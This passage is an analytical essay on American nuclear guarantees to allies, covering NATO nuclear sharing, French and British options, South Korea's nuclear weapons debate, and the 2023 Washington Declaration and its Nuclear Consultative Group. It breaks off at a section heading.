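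According to NATO's 2022 factsheet on nuclear sharing, a mission using one of the bombs at Kleine Brogel would need explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, then authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues do not see why a British prime minister would have to authorise the release of American bombs, and they doubt that this much consultation could happen in a real war. The Australian scholar Des Ball remarked in 1989 that it was hard to imagine a more complex decision-making system than NATO's, or one less able to act in time. Once the president had given the order, the American squadron at the base would transfer the bomb to the Belgian air force, whose pilots would take off with it.

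Belgium could stop its aircraft from delivering American nuclear bombs by keeping its pilots on the ground. A host can also restrict what US forces do on its territory. Turkey does not let the United States keep nuclear-capable aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so they would have to fly in during a crisis to collect the bombs stored there.

However, a host's refusal would barely affect what Washington could do. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) counts about 5,042 US warheads, of which some 1,342 are awaiting dismantlement. That leaves a usable stockpile of roughly 3,700, and the bombs in Belgium, at most 15, make up about 0.4 percent of it. The president could order the same strike from a submarine, and no ally could prevent it.

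Official descriptions can make allies' control sound greater than it is. NATO (2026) states that allies "maintain political control of all aspects" of its nuclear deterrence, and that the United States has "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. Both statements can be true only if political control means a say over policy. The 2022 factsheet describes the arrangement more plainly as the sharing of a mission and its political responsibilities, "not the sharing of nuclear weapons".

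### Is it only a symbol?

Betts argues that sharing is mainly symbolic as long as the protector keeps its veto. A host cannot use the bombs if Washington abandons it, and cannot stop Washington from using other nuclear weapons if it fears being dragged into a nuclear war. Sharing therefore does not change who has the authority to start a nuclear war. In Betts's account, the allies stopped complaining about this after the 1960s because American troops had become a permanent presence in Europe and the danger of war seemed to recede.

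On control, Betts is right, and NATO's own texts agree. The case for sharing has to rest on what it does for allies' beliefs.

One argument is that participation gives allies knowledge and influence before a crisis. NATO claims it gives them a role in deciding nuclear policy that "otherwise they would not have". A Dutch defence minister who attends the planning group can question American plans, and Dutch pilots rehearse the mission every year in the Steadfast Noon exercise. This is a real benefit, but it comes almost entirely in peacetime. In a fast-moving war, a small host would rely on the clause promising consultation if time permits.

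Basing also exposes Americans to the same danger as their hosts. Alberque observes that Russia could destroy every nuclear-capable NATO aircraft and every American nuclear weapon in Europe by hitting seven air bases. Such an attack would kill American personnel on allied soil, which would make it hard for a president to stay out of the war. Schelling thought the garrison in West Berlin had the same effect. But basing also gives Russia a reason to strike those bases early, so the host accepts a greater risk of entrapment in return for reassurance against abandonment. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that foreign nuclear deployments made no detectable difference to attacks, which suggests that such deployments may not deter enemies much.

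The expense also doesn't prove much about American resolve. By 2023, NATO was finishing a 13-year, $384 million programme to improve security and communications at the storage sites. That is about $30 million a year, part of it paid by the allies themselves. In Fearon's terms, this is a small sunk cost that a protector with no intention of fighting could easily afford. Removing the bombs may be more informative than keeping them. Washington could not remove them without alarming every host, so as long as they stay, allies know that it has not taken one conspicuous step towards abandonment.

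Many allies value nuclear sharing even without control of the weapons. Poland asked for a larger role in 2023. In June 2026, Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were discussing their nuclear role with the United States, and Finland's parliament lifted a national ban on nuclear weapons. All three border Russia or its territory of Kaliningrad. The bombs were unpopular where the threat felt more distant. A motion to remove them from Belgium narrowly failed in 2020, and two of the three parties that formed Germany's new government in 2021 had campaigned for their removal. The debate in both countries largely ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

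This pattern fits Betts's view better than it first seems to, since Betts accepts that symbols matter politically. Frightened governments want a visible sign that the United States is committed. But such a sign reassures them only while they believe in the commitment. A Polish government that had stopped trusting Washington would get little reassurance from American bombs nearby, because Washington would still hold the codes.

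Allies are now more likely to get a role in delivering nuclear bombs than to host them. *The Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that Washington was discussing nuclear deployments in more European countries, but a source cited in Höller (2026), *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, said an agreement was not imminent. NATO declared in 1997 that it had no intention of storing nuclear weapons in countries that joined later, although some analysts believe the pledge stopped applying after Russia seized Crimea.

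Alberque expects Washington to certify more allied F-35As to carry American bombs, which needs no new storage agreement or vote in Congress. The four hosts and Britain should eventually have 213 of these aircraft. Adding those of other allies would bring the total to between 570 and 600, after correcting for Belgium's, which Alberque counts twice. The number of bombs would not change and the United States would keep the codes, so more allies would share the risk without any of them gaining positive control.

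### British and French alternatives

Britain has its own nuclear-armed submarines, but in June 2025 the government announced that it would also buy 12 F-35As and rejoin NATO's nuclear delivery mission, in which allied aircraft carry American bombs. The jets will go to RAF Marham, and Alberque presumes that they would collect their bombs from the American-operated base at Lakenheath.

US nuclear bombs may already be at RAF Lakenheath. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, Alberque concludes that American transport aircraft delivered them between 15 and 18 July 2025, openly enough to suggest that Washington wanted its allies to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* accepts that a 17 July flight from the nuclear depot in New Mexico is a strong indicator of a delivery,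 but notes that the security fencing was unfinished and surrounded about ten aircraft shelters, when the American budget had called for 22.

The F-35As will give Britain a second way to deliver nuclear weapons, but Britain can use it only if the American president agrees. *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* (Bowen, 2026) argues instead for a second system under sovereign British control. Britain's acceptance of an American veto suggests how expensive independence is, even for a country that already makes warheads.

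France offers allies nuclear protection that does not depend on a decision by Washington. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France stated that their nuclear forces would remain independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both, though they did not say the response would be nuclear. President Macron went further in March 2026 with a policy called "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear strike aircraft could deploy temporarily in other European countries. France will also enlarge its arsenal.

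Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain have said they intend to discuss nuclear cooperation with France, and Poland has shown interest. Norway signed a defence agreement with France in May 2026 and announced it would join nine other European countries in working out how French weapons can contribute to European security.

None of these partners would control the use of French weapons, because French presidents have always reserved that decision for themselves. A partner would have even less of a role than a NATO host, since the aircraft would be French. But it would gain a second government that might respond to an attack. NATO argues that separate centres of decision complicate an enemy's calculations, and by the same logic they should ease an ally's fear of abandonment. If an ally thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington would help and a 20 percent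 chance that Paris would, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52 percent.

The American and French decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. Anything that frightened the United States into staying out would probably frighten France too, and France has a smaller arsenal. If France stayed out whenever the United States did, the French offer would add nothing to the 40 percent. The offer is worth most in the case that worries Europeans now, where an American president stays out for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as a quarrel with the allies.

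### American commitment after Ankara

NATO's leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad" commitment to defend one another at their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) mentions the alliance's own nuclear capabilities only once, in a list of what its defence rests on, and does not mention nuclear sharing. The Nuclear Planning Group had gone further on 18 June, promising in its first statement since 2007 to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning.

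The Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026) notes that the last five summit declarations used the word "ironclad". Optimists conclude that nothing has changed, while pessimists worry that anyone thought the word might be missing. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) reports that President Trump dodged a direct question about whether the United States would be there if allies were attacked, which gave the pessimists more evidence.

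The Pentagon's "NATO 3.0" plan would make Europeans primarily responsible for their own conventional defence, with the United States providing nuclear deterrence and more limited conventional support. *At the NATO Summit, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling* (Fix and Terkhorn, 2026) cites reports that Washington may cut the number of F-15 and F-16 fighters it assigns to NATO by a third and the number of strategic bombers by half. Washington has already announced that it will remove about 5,000 troops from Germany. On 18 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which is due to finish in mid-December.

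Withdrawing American troops from Europe while keeping the bombs there would test Betts's explanation of why sharing seemed to work. If allies felt safe because American soldiers were in Europe permanently, the bombs will reassure them less once many of those soldiers have gone. Schelling's reasoning supports the same prediction, since a president can more easily stay out of a war that kills fewer Americans.

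The effect will vary between allies. Kacprzyk (2026), in *The Ankara Summit*, sees a chance that Poland, which Trump praised at the summit, will get a larger permanent American force. Other allies have less reason for confidence, because Trump said after the summit that the future of American troops in Europe would depend on allies' positions on Greenland and Iran, which are unrelated to the threat of a Russian attack.

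## Why does South Korea keep debating its own nuclear weapons?

South Korea has already experienced the kind of withdrawal that some Europeans now fear. The United States pulled one army division out of the country in 1971, announced in 1977 that it planned to remove the other, and withdrew its nuclear weapons in 1991. President Park Chung-hee responded to the first withdrawal by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, which Washington forced him to abandon. South Koreans now openly discuss building nuclear weapons, and American behaviour is only part of the reason.

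### Park Chung-hee's secret programme

In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies should take on more of their own defence, a policy known as the Nixon Doctrine. The timing alarmed Seoul, because North Korean commandos had tried to kill Park the year before and Washington had responded cautiously. In 1971 Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops, over Park's objections.

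Betts dates Park's secret nuclear plan to that same year. A congressional investigation reported in 1978 that a committee of Korean officials had voted to recommend building nuclear weapons. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Park's government chose plutonium and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant to extract it from spent reactor fuel.

India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, led American officials to examine such purchases more closely. President Ford's administration pressed Seoul and Paris to cancel the sale, and threatened to withhold financing for a Korean power reactor. Seoul gave up the plant in January 1976. A few months later, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that Washington would review its entire relationship with South Korea if Park still pursued nuclear weapons.

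Ford's officials also reassured South Korea by publicly confirming that the United States kept nuclear weapons there and by dropping a plan to abolish a joint American and Korean military organisation. In the earlier inequality, Washington raised C, the cost of becoming independent, and r, the ally's trust, at the same time.

President Carter nearly undid this by announcing that the remaining division would leave too. To make up for the planned cuts, the two countries set up a Combined Forces Command in 1978, which still exists, under an American general who would lead both armies in wartime. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, after a long fight in Washington and a new intelligence estimate that the North Korean army was much larger than previously thought.

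### The bombs leave in 1991

Seoul did not revive Park's programme when the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea, so it was not simply reacting to every American withdrawal. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered home American ground-launched nuclear weapons from around the world, mainly to persuade Moscow to do the same while the Soviet Union was collapsing. Washington soon decided to remove its air-dropped bombs from South Korea as well, and in December President Roh Tae-woo announced that the country had no nuclear weapons on its soil.

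Roh's government then agreed with North Korea that neither country would make or host nuclear weapons, or possess plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The North broke the agreement, but the South still has no such plants, which is the main technical obstacle to a South Korean bomb.

Several things made this withdrawal easier to accept than Nixon's. American troops stayed, and the president could still order a nuclear strike from submarines or from bombers based elsewhere. The North had not yet tested a bomb, and Moscow had just opened diplomatic relations with Seoul. If the South Korean government thought war was becoming less likely, it did not need to trust the United States as much.

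In 2004 the South Korean government admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 without telling international inspectors. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, but Americans who suspect Seoul's motives can still cite the experiments.

### Would Washington trade Los Angeles for Seoul?

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth and most powerful in September 2017. That year it also tested missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. Until then, a president who defended Seoul put American troops and bases in Asia at risk. Now the president would have to consider whether to "trade Los Angeles for Seoul", as Betts puts it. The North would gain a great deal without firing a missile at Los Angeles if fear of one made a president hesitate for a few days while its army advanced.

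Europeans have faced the same question since the late 1950s, and most stayed under the American nuclear umbrella. South Korea's position is worse in one respect. Betts points out that it has no ally of military consequence besides the United States, whereas Europeans can also hope for help from Britain or France.

In another respect, the American promise is easier to believe in Korea than it was in Cold War Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States after absorbing an American strike. North Korea has a much smaller arsenal, and the United States has missile interceptors in Alaska and California designed for an attack of about that size. This advantage shrinks as North Korea's arsenal grows. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in Asia Times that a common estimate of the arsenal is about 50 warheads, but that Lee Sang-kyu, an analyst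 at a South Korean defence institute, puts it in the triple digits.

The North's stated rules for using its weapons also frighten South Koreans. A 2022 law allows a nuclear strike if the North judges that an attack on important strategic targets is imminent, and provides for an automatic strike if enemy forces endanger the leader's control of the arsenal.

On 11 January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, said that if the North Korean threat grew more serious, South Korea might host American tactical nuclear weapons, or "we could acquire our own nuke as well". He added that Korean scientists could do it quickly. In *Eyes Wide Open* (2024), Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls these the first public remarks by a South Korean head of state on building nuclear weapons. But President Park Chung Hee told an American newspaper in 1975 that South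 Korea would build its own if it lost the American umbrella. Park was describing what would follow an American withdrawal, whereas Yoon spoke while President Biden was courting allies and no withdrawal was planned. This suggests that the North's weapons can revive the idea without any provocation from Washington.

### What the different camps want

Supporters of an independent nuclear force argue that South Korea can rely only on its own president to retaliate for an attack on Seoul. Robert Kelly and Min-hyung Kim, political scientists at South Korean universities, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2025, arguing that the North's long-range missiles had weakened the American guarantee and that President Trump's return had weakened it further. Two years earlier, Kim had predicted that growing public support would leave the government "no choice but to go nuclear on its own". Cheong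 Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, has argued for a South Korean bomb since at least 2022.

Others would rather host or share American nuclear weapons than build Korean ones. Hong Joon-pyo, a conservative presidential candidate in 2017, campaigned to bring back American tactical nuclear weapons and later called for NATO-style nuclear sharing. In 2024 Roger Wicker, then the leading Republican on the US Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed exploring both options.

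Redeploying American nuclear bombs to South Korea would put them and their crews within range of the North's artillery and missiles as a tripwire, but Korean pilots would have no role in delivering them. Nuclear sharing would train Korean pilots to deliver the bombs, but the United States would keep the codes, as it does in Europe. Neither arrangement would help Seoul if an American president refused to act.

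A fourth camp would settle for latency, the means to build a bomb quickly. Cronin associates this "nuclear-ready" option with Song Min-soon, a former foreign minister. South Korea would need enrichment or reprocessing, which it could also justify as serving its civilian power stations, and it would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States abandoned it, South Korea could then build a bomb sooner. However, North Korea would not know how close the South was to a bomb, so it might feel threatened long before the South had a weapon to deter it.

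The last camp prefers to keep relying on the United States. It includes Cha and President Lee Jae-myung, a liberal in office since June 2025. Its members don't necessarily think the American promise is certain, but they think the alternatives are worse. Their argument with the bomb's supporters is mostly about the downsides of each option.

### What a Korean bomb would cost

The legal problem is the easiest to avoid. The American scholars Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press have argued that the North's arsenal entitles South Korea to use the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause. But even after a lawful exit, other countries could stop trading with South Korea. Its reactors produce about 30 percent of its electricity using imported uranium, which foreign suppliers provide on condition that Seoul uses it peacefully.

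Trade is the objection Lee stresses most. Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation* reports that the president said of sanctions at a June 2026 press conference, "We simply cannot afford to become like North Korea." Exports of goods and services equal more than 40 percent of South Korea's economy, so his concern is reasonable.

The comparison with the North is still exaggerated. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, as its law required, and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. South Korea makes memory chips and ships that other countries would struggle to replace, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But China punished Korean companies and cut tourism in 2017 because Seoul had let the United States install a missile defence system called THAAD, and it would probably do more if South Korea built a bomb.

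The North might also attack before the first South Korean weapons were ready. While 28,500 American troops remain in the country, a strike on a South Korean nuclear site would risk a war with the United States. If the United States withdrew them because of the weapons programme, South Korea would face the North for some years with neither American troops nor its own bomb. Supporters therefore need Washington to accept the programme, or at least not to withdraw its troops over it.

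Lee's other objection is that Japan or Taiwan might follow if South Korea armed itself. Cha raises the same possibility and adds that Russia and China would see a new threat on the peninsula. Supporters can reply that Japan has its own reasons for restraint, including strong public opposition, and that neighbors have often not followed when a country acquired nuclear weapons. Nobody can know in advance how the region would respond. But the danger would be shared by everyone there, and a South Korean government weighing its own survival may discount it.

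A president who plays down alliances changes this calculation, because allies trust Washington less and have less to fear from defying it. Cha asked a former Trump administration official whether Trump would support a South Korean bomb, and the official thought Trump would probably not care either way.

The earlier inequality shows how a small loss of trust and a small fall in the cost of independence could together change South Korea's choice, even if neither would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a crisis is 0.1 and abandonment would mean a loss of 100 for South Korea. With trust at 0.8, relying on Washington carries an expected loss of 2, less than an independence cost of 2.4, so Seoul stays. If only trust falls, to 0.78, the expected loss rises to 2.2, which is still less than 2.4. If only the cost of independence falls, to 2.1, it is still more than the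 expected loss of 2. If both fall, the expected loss of 2.2 exceeds the cost of 2.1, and independence becomes the better choice.

### What Korean experts told CSIS

Polls usually find that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Gallup Korea put support at 65 percent in August 2026. The people who would advise a president on the decision are more cautious.

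*Breaking Bad* (Cha 2024) reports a CSIS survey of South Korean "strategic elites", meaning academics, think tank experts, legislators, business leaders, and current and former officials. CSIS sent an online questionnaire to 1,094 of them between January and March 2024, and 175 replied. Of those who replied, 34 percent said South Korea should acquire nuclear weapons, 53 percent said it should not and 13 percent were unsure.

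Among opponents, 43 percent gave sanctions and loss of international standing as their main reason, a larger share than chose damage to the American alliance or an arms race. About 71 percent of non-supporters did not think nuclear weapons would make the country safe, while 95 percent of supporters thought they would. Supporters were mostly thinking about North Korea, and only 2 percent mentioned prestige. Of the supporters, 68 percent were conservative and 10 percent progressive, while opponents came from across the political spectrum.

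The best-known result is that 51 percent of respondents who did not support a South Korean bomb moved towards it when the survey described a US "America First" policy that denigrated allies and sought retrenchment. The summary of *Breaking Bad* calls this group "those opposed", and NK News repeats this. The main text refers to those who "did not support" a nuclear South Korea, which could include the undecided, and Betts reads it that way.

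If the 51 percent applies only to opponents, switching adds 27 points (51 percent of 53), and support rises from 34 to 61 percent. If it also applies to the undecided, switching adds 34 points (51 percent of 66), and support rises to 68 percent. Either way, support becomes a clear majority, about as large as the majority among the public.

A more serious problem with this result is the wording of the question. As printed in *Eyes Wide Open*, it asked respondents how their "support for a nuclear South Korea" would change. A firm opponent could answer that it would increase and still oppose the bomb. Cha treats these answers as changes of mind, so 61 and 68 percent are probably upper limits on the support that such a policy would produce.

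The sample was also small. Only about 93 respondents opposed the bomb, so any percentage of them would have a margin of error of about ten points even with random sampling. CSIS did not sample randomly. It found respondents through public websites, its own mailing list and Cha's network, and people who have dealings with an American think tank may trust the alliance more than their colleagues do. A 2023 survey of Korean international relations scholars offers some support for the CSIS result, since 62 percent of them opposed a Korean bomb.

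The survey also asked how South Korea should go nuclear if it had to. Among supporters, 54 percent preferred an independent force, although Betts writes that they preferred sharing. Among non-supporters, 61 percent ranked sharing first and 71 percent ranked an independent force last. Bringing back American weapons was the least popular option overall. So if American abandonment did persuade many experts to accept nuclear weapons, a good number would still ask the United States to share its own. Washington could then probably prevent a South Korean bomb by offering a larger role, if South Koreans still believed the offer.

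### Talking about a bomb without building one

The debate also continues because it has sometimes won concessions from Washington. When Park's programme ended, the United States kept a joint military body it had planned to abolish. Three months after Yoon's remark, it agreed to the Washington Declaration, which gave South Korea a larger say in nuclear planning. Cha describes the declaration as an exchange in which Seoul publicly reaffirmed its commitment to stay non-nuclear. CSIS's *How China Views South Korea's Nuclear Debate* suggests that further pressure from Seoul could bring more visible American nuclear deployments to the region.

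South Korea's threat to build nuclear weapons works only if Washington thinks Seoul might carry it out, and cares. The threat also hurts South Korea when it wants something that could help it build a bomb. In June 2026 the former American official Eliot Kang warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate negotiations over nuclear submarines, according to Lee Hyo-jin (2026) in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*.

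### Submarines and enrichment under President Lee

American signals alone do not decide how interested Seoul is in a bomb. Trump's return in 2025 gave the government a reason to move closer to one, but it moved away, at least officially, because South Koreans elected a liberal, Lee, after Yoon attempted martial law and was removed from office. Lee rules out nuclear weapons and wants North Korea to freeze its programme, then reduce it and finally dismantle it. The Korea Times' *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026) reports that he considers anything faster unrealistic.

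The conservative opposition wants more than that. Its floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sig, said in September that the party would look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence, according to The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026). A conservative victory at the next presidential election could put the subject back on the government's agenda whatever Washington does.

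Lee has meanwhile obtained American backing for two things Seoul had wanted for years. In October 2025 Trump approved South Korean submarines that would run on nuclear power and carry conventional weapons. Lee argued that diesel submarines cannot stay submerged long enough to track North Korean and Chinese boats. In a joint fact sheet in November, quoted in the Asan Institute's *One Year of Trump 2.0* (2026), Washington also promised to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Ellen Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (2026) notes that Seoul had failed to get advance consent for either activity in the negotiations for its 2015 nuclear agreement with Washington.

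Lee says the submarines will not lead to nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not forbid nuclear propulsion. But enrichment would bring South Korea closer to a bomb, because the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations, submarines and weapons. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Getting one kilogram of uranium-235 takes about 141 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent, or 1.1 kilograms at the 90 percent typical of weapons. A plant that reaches 20 percent has therefore removed about 97 percent of the unwanted material by weight.

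The submarine project is further along than enrichment. A review committee approved its basic plan on 6 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026). The project starts in 2027. The first boat should launch in the mid-2030s and enter service later that decade. Washington has agreed to a design that uses uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Media reports put the cost at 28.9 trillion won, about $21.3 billion, for at least three 8,000-ton boats, but the government has not settled the budget.

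South Korea still has no fuel for its planned nuclear-powered submarines. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that Seoul hopes to get it through Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which covers military nuclear cooperation. That route would leave the existing civilian nuclear agreement unchanged. Korean officials cite American help with Australia's nuclear-powered submarines as a precedent. So far the two sides have held one vice-ministerial meeting. Frederick Fleitz, a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council, said in November that the leaders' commitments on submarines and other matters "seemed to have stalled".

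Congress may slow them further. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, expects the party's many non-proliferation advocates to seek more constraints. A South Korean defence official pointed instead to both parties' long-standing support for the alliance.

If the fuel comes from the United States, the submarines will strengthen South Korea's navy without making it more independent. Reactors that run on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent usually need refuelling during a submarine's life, so a future American president could keep Korean submarines in port by refusing to supply fuel. Seoul could end that dependence by enriching its own uranium, which is why American opponents of proliferation are likely to resist enrichment more than the submarines themselves.

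## What did the 2023 Washington Declaration change?

On 26 April 2023, President Biden and President Yoon issued the Washington Declaration to mark the alliance's 70th anniversary. It gave South Korea some of the say it wants in American nuclear planning. The declaration is a joint statement rather than a treaty, so no legislature voted on it and a later president of either country can drop it.

Yoon's talk of a Korean bomb three months before the declaration looks partly like a bargaining move. Alexander Hynd and Max Broad, in Pacific Forum's *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies* (2025), cite a US indictment of an alleged unregistered agent for the South Korean government. In a transcript from 10 January 2023 included in the indictment, the agent's alleged handler explained that Seoul wanted a nuclear consultation group with a part in decisions. Yoon made his remark the next day. His national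 security adviser later said that the Americans had suggested writing a separate document. Both accounts can be true, since Seoul wanted the group and Washington wanted a written commitment to stay non-nuclear.

### What each side promised

The main American promise, in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023), was to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. A president with minutes to decide could act without consulting Seoul and still keep that promise. The promise covers only the peninsula, so it would not oblige the United States to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons against China in a war over Taiwan, although China might strike American bases in South Korea in return. Any consultation must also be consistent with the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out when the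 United States might use nuclear weapons, and Washington can rewrite that document without Seoul's agreement.

Biden also promised that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South would meet a "swift, overwhelming and decisive response". The full range of American capabilities, including nuclear weapons, backs that commitment, but the wording does not guarantee a nuclear response.

The two governments also created the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) and agreed to plan how South Korean conventional forces would support American nuclear operations. They set up a simulation in which officials talk through a nuclear crisis. The United States promised to send "strategic assets", chiefly bombers and missile submarines, to the peninsula more regularly.

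In return, South Korea declared "full confidence" in American commitments and acknowledged its "enduring reliance" on the American deterrent. Yoon reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the civilian nuclear agreement with Washington, which limits what South Korea can do with nuclear fuel. Both already bound South Korea, so it took on no new legal duty. But the declaration made building a bomb politically harder, because a later president would have to disown a signed statement of confidence in the United States. This is the kind of hand-tying that Fearon described, done here by the protected state. The conservative newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* complained that the declaration had tightened the country's "nuclear shackles".

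Washington kept the decision to use nuclear weapons entirely to itself, so South Korea gained neither positive nor negative control. At the press conference with Yoon, Biden said he had "sole authority" over the decision. Yoon's deputy security adviser, Kim Tae-hyo, still predicted that South Koreans would feel they were sharing American nuclear weapons. Within days, the White House's East Asia director told reporters, "I don't think that we see this as a de facto nuclear sharing," according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023).

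### How the Nuclear Consultative Group works

Senior defence officials from the United States and South Korea chair the Nuclear Consultative Group, and diplomats, intelligence officers and military commanders attend. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The United States of America-Republic of Korea Nuclear Consultative Group* (2025) describes two main meetings a year, alternating between the countries, with working-level meetings in between. The chairs report to their defence ministers and, through them, to the two presidents. The group has also set up a course on American nuclear strategy for Korean officials.

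The Nuclear Consultative Group prepares for a crisis but would not run one. If satellites showed North Korea readying a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead, the two presidents would talk over a secure line while their staffs followed procedures the group had written and rehearsed. The South Korean president could object to a target close to Seoul or ask Washington to wait, but the American president would decide alone. The group's value therefore depends on whether its procedures would get South Korean views to the White House in time to influence the decision.

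Most of those procedures are in guidelines that defence officials signed on 11 July 2024. The text is secret, but Korea Pro's *Washington and Seoul rush to cement nuclear pact before 2024 US elections* (2023) had reported that it would cover the sharing of sensitive nuclear information, crisis consultation and a real-time channel between the leaders. Kim Tae-hyo told reporters that American nuclear weapons were now "specifically being assigned to missions on the Korean Peninsula", according to the American broadcaster VOA. Experts quoted in ABC News' *US and South Korea sign joint nuclear deterrence guidelines* said this did not mean stationing weapons there permanently.

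The document is secret, so nobody outside the two governments can check Kim's reading against it. Such plans can reassure the officials who read them, but voters have to rely on their government's account, and Kim had already overstated the declaration once.

Progress on information sharing has been slow. The White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023) lists rules for sharing and protecting information among the group's first tasks, but the two countries signed security guidelines for that purpose only in June 2026, almost three years later. NATO countries that host U.S. nuclear weapons have long had formal agreements on exchanging nuclear information.

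The Nuclear Consultative Group has outlasted the presidencies of both its founders. Kim Yeol Soo, a South Korean military analyst, warned in 2024 that cooperation could suffer under Trump, and it did slow down. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Press Statement on the Fourth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2025), issued ten days before Trump took office, the chairs planned to meet in South Korea in the first half of 2025, but they met in Washington that December. Washington was not solely responsible for the delay, since South Korea removed one president and elected another during that time.

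The American side has also become more junior. White House officials convened the first meeting and, according to the White House's *Joint Press Statement on Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023), the second. The 2025 fact sheet put the chairs at assistant secretary level. In June 2026 the American chair was Robert Soofer, a deputy assistant secretary, one rank lower. A junior official may know more about nuclear planning than a senior one, but has less access to the president, whose decision South Korea hopes to influence.

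### Korean forces in an American nuclear operation

Conventional-nuclear integration means that South Korea's non-nuclear forces would support an American nuclear strike, though Korean pilots would not carry nuclear bombs. Sohn traces the idea to NATO's SNOWCAT scheme and lists the likely contributions as surveillance, precision strikes and air defence. If an American bomber had to reach an underground launch site, for example, Korean drones might locate the site and Korean missiles might destroy the radars along the way.

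Having South Korean conventional forces support American nuclear operations could do more for South Korea than the promise to consult. American planners who want Korean aircraft in the air have to tell Korean commanders roughly where and when a nuclear weapon might go off, so the aircraft don't fly into the blast. That gives South Korea advance information that a consultation clause might not. But South Korea has as little leverage as the NATO countries that host American nuclear weapons, since the U.S. president could launch from a submarine instead.

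Military staffs have done much of this work. By January 2025, the work involved South Korea's new Strategic Command, which runs the country's most powerful conventional weapons, and the American command responsible for nuclear forces. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Press Statement on the 3rd Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) Meeting* (2024), the two sides had already discussed specific options for joint operations. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2024) lists investment and exercises among the later tasks.

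Seoul plans to take over wartime command from the United States. A Korean general would then direct the conventional battle, while the American president kept control of nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026) notes that this has raised questions about how the allies would coordinate conventional and nuclear operations. Some South Korean analysts think the American nuclear umbrella will be credible after the transfer only if the two are integrated.

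### How it compares with NATO's planning group

South Korean officials drew on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group when they asked for their own body, but the resemblance is limited.

| | NATO's Nuclear Planning Group | US-South Korean NCG |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Alliance body founded in 1966 | Joint statement by two presidents in 2023 |
| Members | Every NATO ally except France | The United States and South Korea |
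| Main meetings | Defence ministers | Officials below ministerial rank |
| American bombs on allied soil | An estimated 100 to 120 in Europe | None since 1991 |
| Allied pilots who would drop them | Yes, from four host countries | No |
| Conventional support | SNOWCAT | Conventional-nuclear integration |
| Promise to consult | If time permits | "Every effort", for use on the peninsula |
| Final decision | American president | American president |

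South Korea is the only ally in the NCG, and the group deals with one main threat, so its discussions can go into detail that 31 governments with different fears would struggle to reach. NATO's host countries have the advantage in other respects. Their ministers take part in person, and NATO's description of a mission with the shared bombs includes approval by its planning group, a role the NCG does not have even on paper.

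Hynd and Broad advise Washington to explain these differences publicly. This makes sense because a promise that the public overestimates can damage trust later. A South Korean voter who believed in 2023 that the country shared American nuclear weapons, and learned in a crisis that it did not, might trust the United States less than one who had never heard of the declaration.

### A submarine in Busan

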